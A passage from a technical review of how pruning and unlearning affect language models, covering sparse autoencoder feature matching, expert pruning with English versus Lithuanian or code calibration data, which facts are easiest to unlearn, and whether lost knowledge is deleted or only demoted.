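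The most serious doubt, raised earlier, is that the autoencoders for the original and pruned models may have started training from the same random numbers. With different starting values, hardly any features matched, even on the same unpruned model. Yet when Borobia and colleagues compared the original Llama model with a version pruned to 30% sparsity with Wanda, 95.7% of the rarest features matched. Pruning should make matches harder to find. Chance can't explain them either, because two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space usually have a similarity of only about 0.03, where 1 means identical.

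The high match rate among rarely active features could arise if the original and pruned models' autoencoders began training from the same values. Their features would have matched perfectly before training, and the rarely active ones may have changed little since. The match rate would then reflect how little those features had learned rather than how well they survived pruning. This has not been established, but training the autoencoders from different starting values would test it.

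Another team's finding that features matched well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models probably also depended on a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded this after learning from the autoencoders' developers at DeepMind that the whole collection used the same seed. The strength of this effect may vary, though. When Li trained two autoencoders from the same starting values but with the data in a different order, their overlap fell to 0.300, compared with 0.198 after training for autoencoders with different starting values. The shared start had a modest effect, and these figures cover all features rather than the rarely active ones.

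When autoencoders are trained from independent starting values, rare features tend to match across them less often than common ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Features that reappeared in almost every autoencoder were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in almost none. These less reproducible features often responded to punctuation or word fragments, and masking them did little harm to the model's predictions. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least likely to recur, although the trend between the extremes was less clear.

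Repeating the experiment with independent starting values would therefore require a baseline, because rare features would then match poorly even without pruning. Researchers would have to measure the match rate at each level of activity between two autoencoders trained on the unpruned model, then see how much further it falls when one of them is trained on the pruned model instead.

A cleaner approach is to use one autoencoder for both models. This is practical, since *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* reports that an autoencoder trained on the original model works only slightly less well on a compressed one. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept the autoencoders fixed in this way and found that magnitude pruning disrupted them more than Wanda or SparseGPT did. They trace the damage to a quantity they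 call perturbation energy:

*ε*² = *λ*₁ · ‖Δ*W v*₁‖² + *λ*₂ · ‖Δ*W v*₂‖² + …

Here Δ*W* is the change that pruning makes to a layer's weights. Each *v* is a direction in the layer's inputs, and *λ* is now the average squared strength of that direction. SparseGPT approximately minimises this sum, and Wanda minimises a simpler version of it.

The formula suggests that rare features should be more exposed. Suppose one direction has a strength of 1 on half of all tokens and another has the same strength on 0.1% of them. Their *λ* values are 0.5 and 0.001, so the same disturbance adds 500 times as much to the total when it affects the common direction. A rule that keeps the total low can therefore still badly distort the rare direction. To check whether this happens, researchers could sort the features of a fixed autoencoder by activation rate and see how many still respond to the same tokens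 after pruning.

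## Languages and skills missing from the calibration data

In an ordinary ("dense") language model, nearly every weight helps to process every token, so it is hard to tell which weights a piece of knowledge depends on. This is easier to observe in mixture-of-experts models, because their routers leave most experts idle on any given token and researchers can count how often the router selects each expert for English, Lithuanian or Python. Engineers also prune these models by deleting the experts that contribute least to a sample of text, and no other common form of pruning more closely resembles the rule in nerve fibres.

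### How a router shares out the work

Each mixture-of-experts layer in the models discussed here has between 8 and 256 experts. When a token arrives, the router scores all of them, picks the top few (two to eight, depending on the model) and gives these weights that add up to 1. The experts' combined output for token *x* is

*h*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*) · *f*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*) · *f*₂(*x*) + …

where each *f* is the output of a selected expert and each *g* is its weight. The other experts contribute nothing.

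To prune the model, engineers score every expert on the calibration data and delete the lowest-scoring share in each layer. The number of experts per token stays the same, so where the router would have picked a deleted expert, it now picks the next one on its list. Lasby and colleagues show that the main part of the resulting error on a token is at most

*g*ⱼ(*x*) · (‖*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖ + ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*)‖)

where *j* is the deleted expert and *i* its replacement. The damage is small if the router gave the deleted expert a weight of 0.05, but can be large if it gave it 0.6. Tokens that never used the deleted expert come through that layer unchanged. Pruning can therefore ruin one language and spare another, provided the two use different experts.

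Like axons, experts compete for a limited number of places, and those that remain take over the tokens of those removed, though usually without further training to handle them.

### Pruning with English and with Lithuanian text

Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent archive from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, compared with 42.6% for English. In their November 2026 study, Rasymas and Kvedaras drew six calibration samples from Wikipedia and from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, which exist in both languages. The samples were in English, in Lithuanian or half in each. With each sample, they used the REAP rule to remove 25% or 50% of the experts from four models, producing 48 pruned versions. They then tested both languages on 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, on translation and on predicting Wikipedia text.

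When a quarter of the experts were removed using English calibration data, the models lost a median of 1.7 points of English comprehension and 21.4 points of Lithuanian comprehension. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-30B calibrated on English Europarl text, English accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3%, while Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, no better than guessing. Only Gemma 4, calibrated on English Wikipedia, also lost a lot of English comprehension (19.7 points).

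Lithuanian calibration closed most of the gap between the losses in Lithuanian and English. The table shows how many more points of comprehension the models lost in Lithuanian than in English, on average. It also covers mixed samples and heavier pruning.

| Calibration text | 25% of experts removed | 50% of experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| Lithuanian | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Half of each | 5.6 | 6.2 |

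Lithuanian comprehension can drop even when the gap is small. With half its experts removed, Gemma 4 did no better than guessing in Lithuanian with all six calibration samples, and in English with four of them. The other three models lost 6–15 points of Lithuanian comprehension even when calibrated on Lithuanian.

Translation into Lithuanian broke down too. After pruning at 25% with English calibration data, about a third of the words in the models' completed translations looked Lithuanian but appeared in neither the reference translations nor the unpruned models' output. One was "pristatėjo", where the original model had correctly written "pristatė" ("presented"). With Lithuanian calibration data, the share was 6.2%, which probably reflects ordinary variation in wording.

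Neither subject matter nor the amount of text explains the benefit of Lithuanian calibration. Averaged over both levels of pruning, switching from English to Lithuanian text raised Lithuanian comprehension by 21.3 points with Wikipedia and by 29.7 points with Europarl, where both samples covered the same debates. The Lithuanian samples held only about half as much text as the English ones, because all samples had the same number of tokens and Lithuanian needs more tokens per word.

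### The experts that English calibration deleted

When the calibration text came from the same source, 90–94% of the experts kept at 25% pruning were the same whether the text was in English or Lithuanian. The few that differed mattered a great deal to Lithuanian, especially in the last layers. In those layers of the unpruned models, the eight busiest experts for Lithuanian text handled 55–72% of its routing, while the eight busiest for English handled only 19–39%. English calibration deleted an average of 0.9 to 2.9 of the eight busiest Lithuanian experts per layer, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.7 for Lithuanian calibration.

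Across the 24 versions with a quarter of their experts removed, Lithuanian accuracy tended to fall further when the deleted experts had handled more Lithuanian text (a rank correlation of 0.72). But routing counts poorly predict how much accuracy a model loses. Gemma 4, calibrated on English Europarl text, lost the largest share of its Lithuanian routing yet lost less accuracy than Qwen3-30B. Some experts also matter far more than others. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a finding that deleting three of Qwen3-30B's 6,144 experts can break the model.

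At most 17.1% of the experts deleted from any version had received no calibration tokens. The rest had received some but had low average contributions, so most of the deleted experts were not strictly unused.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an expert's output always has a size of 10, and the router gives it a weight of 0.30 on Lithuanian tokens but only 0.05 on the English tokens that stray into it. REAP averages weight times size, so each Lithuanian token counts as 3.0 and each English token as 0.5. If the sample sends the expert 100 English tokens and nothing else, its score is 0.5. Suppose every expert scoring below 1.2 will be deleted. With *n* Lithuanian tokens added, the score becomes

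(100 × 0.5 + *n* × 3.0) ÷ (100 + *n*)

This exceeds 1.2 once *n* reaches 39. Each sample in the study had about two million tokens, so a very small amount of Lithuanian text could be enough to keep such an expert from being pruned.

Qwen3-30B scored 22.3% on Lithuanian comprehension after calibration on English parliamentary debates, but 67.4% after calibration on English Wikipedia. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that foreign names and other non-English material in Wikipedia activated some of the experts needed for Lithuanian, though they did not test this.

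### Absence from the sample or rarity in training?

All the pruned versions of a model shared the same training, so Lithuanian was equally rare in the training data for each. Yet changing the language of the calibration sample closed most of the gap. Much of the loss in Lithuanian therefore came from its absence from the sample, and its rarity in training alone cannot explain the loss.

English hardly suffered when the calibration text was all Lithuanian, so absence from the calibration data was not enough on its own to damage a language either. English comprehension was never significantly worse than with English calibration and averaged 2.5 points better. With a quarter of the experts removed, the error in predicting English text rose by 5.6% under Lithuanian calibration and 5.2% under English calibration. The error in predicting Lithuanian text rose by 3.2% under Lithuanian calibration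 and 55.2% under English calibration.

This asymmetry may arise because English tokens go to many experts, including ones that Lithuanian also uses in the middle of the network. Calibrating on Lithuanian therefore preserves much of what English relies on, but calibrating on English fails to protect the few experts that Lithuanian relies on near the end. Lithuanian may rely on so few experts because it was rare in the training data. Rarity would then be an indirect cause of the loss, but a study of one small language cannot establish this.

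The smaller gap that remained under Lithuanian calibration looks more like a sign that Lithuanian knowledge is more fragile than English knowledge. Even among questions that the unpruned models had answered correctly in both languages, the models calibrated on Lithuanian lost 8.5% of their Lithuanian answers and 3.8% of their English ones at 25% pruning. This happened even though the deleted experts had handled less of the Lithuanian routing (12.2%) than of the English (15.3%).

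Some of the Lithuanian answers may have been easier to overturn because the models were less sure of them. Before pruning, average accuracy was 92.6% in English and 86.4% in Lithuanian. Counting only answers to which the model gave a probability above one half, the figures were 91.5% and 83.4%. The models therefore gave a probability of one half or less to about 3.5% of their correct Lithuanian answers, compared with 1.2% of their correct English ones. But this fragility did not appear in the other tests. With Lithuanian calibration, the average gap in translation was close to zero, and the models' predictions of Lithuanian text worsened less than their predictions of English.

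### When a missing language survives

Other studies have found that pruned mixture-of-experts models can do well in languages missing from the calibration data. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They used English web text for calibration and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. English calibration remained competitive with calibration in the test language at moderate levels of pruning, but fell behind under heavier pruning.

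All seven are major languages with plenty of text online. Salim and colleagues also point out that training usually pushes routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which leaves many experts with overlapping abilities. If a language's tokens can go to several similar experts, removing one should do little harm to the model's performance in that language.

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, calibrated the same model on translations from English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. They removed half the experts and tested five languages, three of which (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were missing from the calibration sample. Average translation quality fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an easier test than the Lithuanian one, because the sample included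 translations into four languages.

In a further experiment, Martin and colleagues removed three-quarters of the experts and briefly retrained the model. Bengali and Egyptian Arabic recovered less well than the five larger languages, even though they were in the calibration sample and had more retraining examples per language. Being in the calibration data therefore does not guarantee that a language survives, and a major language may suffer little if it is left out.

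Performance in small languages can also drop in dense models, so the problem does not depend on routers. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite work by Rochelle Choenni and Ivan Titov, who found that removing half or more of the weights with Wanda harmed under-represented languages in ways that English tests missed. *The Benchmark Illusion* reports a similar imbalance between English and Swahili. It is less certain that changing the calibration text helps. Chimoto and colleagues, whom Rasymas and Kvedaras also cite, found that non-English and multilingual samples improved text prediction in models compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. But Wibowo and colleagues found that a mixed-language sample was no better than an English one for deciding which layers to remove.

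### Programming without code in the sample

As described earlier, pruning with SparseGPT nearly destroyed a model's programming ability when the calibration sample contained little code. Removing whole experts can do the same. Lasby and colleagues pruned an older version of Qwen3-30B, calibrating on either programming exercises or web pages from C4. They compared REAP with a rule that deletes the experts that receive the fewest tokens.

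| Version of Qwen3-30B | Programming, code sample | Programming, web sample | Multiple choice, web sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 55.8% | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| 25% removed, REAP | 55.1% | 50.8% | 70.2% |
| 25% removed, fewest tokens | 55.3% | 0.0% | 70.9% |
| 50% removed, REAP | 54.1% | 21.7% | 58.0% |
| 50% removed, fewest tokens | 45.2% | 0.0% | 54.5% |

Of the methods here, the token-counting rule most directly removes what is used least, and its results depend heavily on the calibration sample. When it removed a quarter of the experts using web text as the sample, it preserved multiple-choice accuracy slightly better than REAP did but wiped out the programming score. With code as the sample, it didn't harm programming. REAP's averaging protected programming fairly well when 25% of the experts were removed, but much less at 50%.

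A score of zero on the programming exercises may overstate what the model lost. Many of the versions calibrated on web text could not produce coherent output, which the multiple-choice tests do not require because they only compare the probabilities of given answers. The programming exercises were also formatted as chats, and the web pages apparently were not. The web sample may therefore have failed to protect experts needed to follow a request, as well as those needed to write code.

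Models with many small experts generally lost more accuracy when the calibration sample didn't match the task, perhaps because their experts were more specialised. Mixtral, an older model with only eight large experts per layer, scored 29.6% on programming before pruning. After REAP removed a quarter of its experts, it scored 26.3% with the code sample and 23.0% with web text, which is not far below.

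Ranking experts by use can work well when the calibration data matches what the model will be used for. Martin and colleagues ranked experts by the total weight the router gave them, which favours what they call "workhorse" experts over specialists. After they removed half the experts from gpt-oss-20b, translation quality was 0.864, compared with 0.801 for REAP. Part of the difference came from choosing separately how many experts to keep in each layer, but ranking by router weight also beat REAP without this step. They tested only translation, so the model may have lost other skills.

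### A skill that no sample contains

A skill missing from the calibration sample seems more likely to survive pruning if it shares experts with a skill in the sample. Russian and Spanish survived even though the sample contained neither, probably because translation into other languages used many of the same experts. A skill that relies on a narrow set of its own experts is more likely to be lost, however common it was in training.

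Making the sample larger may not help. Salim and colleagues found that more text of the same kind improved general performance only a little. A small amount of text from the relevant subject area could help more. Dong, Peng and colleagues, in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, report that a few examples from a subject area consistently activate the same small set of experts, which the model also uses for other tasks in that area. But engineers can add examples only of skills they think of. Rasymas and Kvedaras mention AIMER, a method that ranks experts from their weights alone. A skill's absence from a sample therefore cannot affect the ranking, although pruning with AIMER may still damage rare skills.

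Training after pruning could also make the choice of calibration sample less important. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), changing the sample's subject matter replaced about a quarter of the selected experts. After further training, however, the resulting dense models differed by only 1.0–1.6 points in average accuracy on general English tests. The training may have made up for a poor choice of experts, but these tests would not show whether a model had lost a small language.

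Even light retraining might recover some of what pruning appears to delete. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, attribute much of the lasting damage from expert compression to leaving the router unchanged after altering the experts, and they propose retraining only the router. If a skill fails partly because its tokens now go to unsuitable experts, the remaining experts may still hold some of that ability.

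## Which facts are easiest to unlearn

According to premise 4, unlearning acts like pruning, so rarely used knowledge should again go first. Researchers have tested several times whether rare facts are easier to remove than popular ones when a developer targets both, with mixed results. They have barely tested whether rare facts suffer more collateral damage when the developer is trying to keep them.

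### How training makes a model forget

Most unlearning methods train the model further on a combined objective,

*L* = *F* + *α* · *R*

where *F* is a forgetting loss on the forget set, *R* is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and *α* sets how much retention counts. The methods differ mainly in *F*.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, the ordinary loss is −log *p*. Gradient ascent uses log *p* instead, so lowering the loss makes the answer less likely. For a one-token answer, the push on the answer's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to

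1 − *p*

Gradient ascent pushes against an answer with a strength of only 0.001 when the model is 99.9% sure of it, but close to 1 once the answer has become unlikely. It therefore keeps pushing after the model has stopped giving the answer, and can wreck the rest of the model.

Preference-based forgetting slows down as it succeeds. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability before unlearning. In its usual form, it multiplies the push from gradient ascent by

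2*p* ÷ (*p* + *p*₀)

This factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 when the answer is a hundredth as likely as before. A variant called SimNPO leaves out the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

Developers can also train the model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions about a fact, but this does not directly target the model's ability to produce that fact in other contexts.

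### Invented biographies

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether how often a fact appears in training affects how well these methods work. They invented 10,000 people with details such as a birthday, birthplace, university and employer, and wrote their biographies from templates. A sixth of the people formed the high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The team trained four small language models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people.

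By the end of training, the models completed nearly all the biographies correctly. They also correctly answered about 80% of the questions about people whose questions they had not seen, in both the high-count group and an equally large low-count group. The comparison is therefore fair, since both groups started with roughly equal accuracy.

The team then used questions about one attribute, such as the employer, to unlearn it for everyone in one group. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed question answering below 20% for either group, but the model retained about 20 points more of its biography completion for the high-count group than for the low-count group. High-count facts were also harder to remove in the larger models and with SimNPO. Larger models kept more of the targeted biographies even though they could no longer answer the questions.

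The exception was training the models to say "I don't know", where frequency made no visible difference. Biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. The models had probably just memorised a new reply to the questions.

The low-count biographies were not very rare, because the models went through the data 100 times. The extra copies in the high-count group also used different wording, and that variety, not just the number of copies, may have made those facts harder to remove. Frequent facts usually appear in more varied wording in real text too, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

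### Real facts with known counts

Krishnan and colleagues next used OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. The facts came from three sets, covering capitals, book authors and mixed Wikipedia questions. In each set, they unlearned either the low-count or the high-count facts and used the medium-count facts as the retain set. The median count in the high-count group was at least 100 times that in the low-count group. For books, the medians were 21,362 in the high-count group and 124 in the low-count group.

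Scores consistently fell further on low-count facts. When unlearning had done similar damage to the model's general usefulness, the model still answered more of the high-count questions than the low-count ones. When it no longer answered high-count questions, it could still judge the correct answers to be true, and its score on that test stayed above 99% of the original.

"Low-count" is relative here too. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, appeared together 44,341 times but belonged to the low-count group for capitals. The counts also depend on exact wording. The question about Shakespeare's *Othello* used the play's full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which occurred near the author's name only 128 times, so the play fell into the low-count group for books. Such mistakes put well-known facts among the rare ones, so they would tend to hide an effect of frequency rather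 than create one.

### Popular facts that stay or take others with them

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,600 facts by the Wikipedia page views of each fact's subject. They tested unlearning on either the least or the most popular facts, usually a tenth of the total, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer.

The models initially scored very low on the rare facts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.051 on the rarest 15% and 0.536 on the most popular 15%. The team therefore fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on the whole collection before testing unlearning. The Llama model then scored 0.97 or higher on both kinds, but it had learned most of the rare facts only during fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares recently learned rare facts with popular facts that the model had often learned much earlier.

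The results for Gemma 7B were consistent with the findings of Krishnan and colleagues. Gradient ascent cut its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but its score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. But even after fine-tuning, this model knew the rare facts much less well than the popular ones.

The results were different for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows its scores after the team unlearned a tenth of the facts. "Gradient difference" is gradient ascent with a retention loss. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the targeted facts while trying to preserve its activations on the retain set.

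| Method | Rare targets | Retained facts | Popular targets | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores on popular facts much more than on rare ones, but unlearning the popular facts also did more damage to the facts meant to be retained. Gradient difference and RMU lowered scores more on rare facts. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, because a weak intervention leaves them in place and a strong one damages other knowledge.

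Another of their experiments makes that conclusion less certain. They varied the retention weight *α* in gradient difference. At *α* = 0.1, the score on popular targets dropped to 0.23 and the score on retained facts to 0.54. At *α* = 0.6, the model kept practically all of both. The score on rare targets changed only from 0.71 to 0.82 over the same range. But at *α* = 0.3, the model scored 0.94 on retained facts whether the targets were popular or rare, and it scored 0.68 on popular targets against 0.77 on rare ones, so it forgot somewhat more of the popular facts for the same collateral damage. Popular facts differ here in how abruptly the model forgets them as *α* falls, which makes it easy to choose a setting that removes too little or too much. The team used a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

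One possible reason for the abruptness is the formula for gradient ascent. When the model is nearly certain of a popular answer, the initial gradient against that answer is tiny, and even a modest retention loss can outweigh it. The gradient grows quickly once the model becomes less certain. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that models store popular facts redundantly because those facts appear in many training documents. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

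After gradient ascent on popular facts, the Llama model lost more than half of its score on the facts it was meant to keep, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%.

### Whether the facts came from pretraining or fine-tuning

A companion study, *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), uses only facts that Llama 3.1 8B could already recall at least approximately. It compares the original pretrained model with a copy fine-tuned on those facts. The main experiments unlearn either the least popular or the most popular 5% of facts about cities, with popularity measured by links between Wikipedia pages. Another language model judged the accuracy of the answers. The results below are for gradient ascent.

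| Model and target | Targets before | Targets after | Retained facts before | Retained facts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The pretrained model lost 37% of its accuracy on the rare facts and 12% on the popular ones. The fine-tuned copy showed the reverse, losing 34% on rare facts and 70% on popular ones. Gradient difference and NPO produced the same reversal. The pattern also held when Borisiuk and colleagues used a mixture of subjects instead of cities. After unlearning, the fine-tuned model again scored lower on popular targets than on rare ones, while the pretrained model scored higher on popular targets.

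The results also depend on how answers are scored. The pretrained model's word-overlap score on popular facts rose from 0.77 to 0.92 during an attempt to remove them. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the procedure acted like extra training on familiar material. But the judged accuracy of the same answers fell, so the model may only have changed how it worded them.

These results help reconcile the earlier ones. The invented biographies and OLMo's facts came from the models' original training, and the rare ones were easier to remove. Llama's scores on popular facts fell further after fine-tuning on the facts in question. Gemma doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it retained popular facts after gradient ascent in the first study, even though it had been fine-tuned. In the companion study, with different facts and settings, gradient ascent reduced a fine-tuned Gemma's score on popular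 facts to zero, while NPO and gradient difference left it above 0.96.

How closely a fact is connected to others may also affect how easily it is unlearned. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) scored questions about Harry Potter and United States senators by how closely the names in them were linked to central figures in the source texts. Before unlearning, models answered well-connected questions more accurately, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations remained positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after unlearning with a method that trains the model to give generic continuations. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they fell to between −0.14 and −0.25, meaning that models tended to answer well-connected questions less accurately than others. Shah and colleagues propose that well-connected facts share weights with many other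 facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

Popular facts are often well connected, which could partly explain why the fine-tuned Llama model lost them so heavily. But Shah and colleagues measured connections rather than training frequency, and the correlations they found are modest.

Trying to unlearn a very rare fact can also harm the model without removing anything. In an experiment from *Confess What You Know* (2026), the forget set included material that the model had never learned. Gradient ascent on this material caused most of the drop in performance on the retain set. A developer who wants to remove a fact seen once in training should therefore first check whether the model knows it.

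### The forget set chooses the target

In unlearning, a developer chooses which facts to remove by putting them in the forget set, so the process does not follow "use it or lose it", even where rare facts are easier to unlearn. An axon branch, by contrast, can disappear because it drives its target less effectively than a neighbour does. If the forget set contains the fact about Paris but not the surveyor's birthplace, unlearning targets the fact about Paris, however often it appeared in the original training data. That frequency affects only how hard the fact is to remove.

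Unlearning also repeatedly uses the facts it removes. Each training step runs a question from the forget set through the model, activates the parts that produce the answer and changes the weights between them. Unlearning doesn't directly target a fact that nobody asks about unless that fact is in the forget set.

Pruning can serve the same purpose, with the usual preference partly reversed. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron the score

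average activity on the forget set ÷ (average activity on the retain set + *ε*)

where activity ignores the sign and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated the process.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to program and has to choose among three neurons.

| Neuron | Activity on code | Activity on other text | Score (ignoring *ε*) |
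|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Neuron B is removed first and neuron C last, even though C is the least active overall. A rule that removed the neurons least active on other text would treat B and C alike. This only partly reverses the pattern of rarely used neurons going first, because B is at risk partly because it is little used outside code, and neuron A outlasts B despite being more active on code. The retain set plays the same role here as calibration data does in ordinary pruning.

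The method worked best when the target shared few neurons with other capabilities. In OPT-6.7B, an open language model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, presumably because programming languages share more neurons with each other. In an image classifier, pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while average accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. The dataset, CIFAR-100, has the same number of images in each class, so rarity can't explain why the classifier stopped recognizing rockets.

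### Which retained knowledge suffers

Collateral damage resembles the pruning problem more closely, because nobody chooses which facts are damaged. Two arguments from pruning suggest that rare knowledge should be especially vulnerable. First, Tran and colleagues derived an upper bound on harm that tends to be higher for smaller groups, and it applies to any change in the weights, including unlearning. Second, the retention loss is an average over the retain set, so it gives little weight to damage to rare facts, just as averaged pruning scores do.

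However, researchers have mostly measured how close the retained knowledge is to the target. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) unlearned 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages on ten topics, one set at a time. With gradient ascent on a Llama 3.1 8B model, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the targeted passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Two gentler methods, including NPO, did much less damage, but they too affected the targeted passages most and other topics least.

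Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, variety and similarity to one another. The distance between the targeted and retained texts was the strongest predictor, and features of the retained text alone were weaker predictors. The features did not include training frequency. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) similarly reports greater losses for individual examples whose internal representations are closer to the forget set.

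One explanation is that different facts share parts of the model. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning that Paris is the capital of France disrupted the recall of other facts, including unrelated ones, because the activations behind them were very similar. Overlap in content can have the same effect. *DUSK* (2025) finds that almost every method substantially damages knowledge that appears in both the forget set and the retain set, even though the developer wants to keep it. This knowledge appears more often in the data than facts found in only one of the sets, but that did not protect it.

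Facts related to the unlearned ones do not always score worse than other retained facts. After gradient ascent on popular facts, the Llama model in *The Silence of the Facts* scored 0.41 on retained facts in general, 0.32 on other facts about the same subjects, and 0.56 on facts that shared an answer with a targeted one. The last score was higher perhaps because some answers were easy to guess.

None of these experiments directly shows whether unlearning does the most harm to the rare facts a model is meant to keep. Borisiuk and colleagues grouped collateral damage by the popularity of the targeted facts, and their retain set excluded both the rarest and the most popular facts. In the companion study, they state that unlearning popular facts left the fine-tuned model's internal activations on rare facts largely intact, and vice versa. But their figures for this cover only the targeted facts,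 and similar activations do not guarantee correct answers. Krishnan and colleagues measured collateral damage on people whose biographies had appeared at the ordinary rate, but did not compare them with untargeted people from the high-count group.

The invented biographies would suit a direct test. Researchers could unlearn facts about a separate set of people and measure how much the model forgets about the high-count and low-count groups, which it initially knows equally well. They would need to keep both groups equally similar to the forget set, because similarity strongly affects forgetting.

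## Whether lost knowledge is deleted or only harder to produce

In the experiments so far, a fact mostly counts as lost when a model stops giving it as an answer. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that pruning or unlearning deletes the fact. One result counts against this claim, because models could still complete some of the invented biographies after unlearning had stopped them from answering questions about the same people.

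Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has deleted that year, the model's weights should be no different, apart from chance, than if the training data had said 1949. In symbols,

*I*(*θ*; *Y*) = 0

where *θ* stands for the weights after unlearning, *Y* for the answer, and *I* for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can check this directly without training many models on different versions of history. Researchers instead use tests on which deletion and demotion (the right answer losing first place but remaining recoverable) should give different results.

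| Test | If the answer is deleted | If the answer is demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | The model does no better than guessing | The model usually picks the right answer |
| Rank of the correct token | Far down the model's candidates | Just below the top |
| Sampling several answers | The right answer appears only as often as luck allows | The right answer appears often |
| Retraining | As slow as in a model that never learned it | Faster |

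### The same questions before and after pruning

*The Benchmark Illusion*, a June 2026 study by Rui Wen and colleagues, uses the tests that need no retraining. The team used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. When the model had to answer in its own words, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

The team then took 200 questions in each of nine languages and looked at those the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and from a list. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but no longer produced it unaided. It rarely got a question wrong in both formats.

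In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For questions the original model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17. A model that always outputs its top-ranked token will miss an answer whose first token has slipped to third or fourth place, and one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Sampling recovered many of the missing answers. On 100 questions per language, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's first choice from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was right barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. When the pruned model's first choice was wrong, ten samples included the right answer 30.2% of the time (59% in Swahili), though a user would still have to identify which one was right.

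Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped, narrowing the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have helped partly by showing the expected style of answer.

Demotion did not explain every loss. Sampling recovered only 12% of the wrong answers in Bengali and Telugu, and in Bengali the worked example narrowed the gap only from 10.0 points to 7.5. Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters lost at least as much of their ability to pick the right answer as of their ability to produce it. Wen and colleagues suggest that smaller models store information less redundantly. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is also small and behaved like the larger Qwen models.

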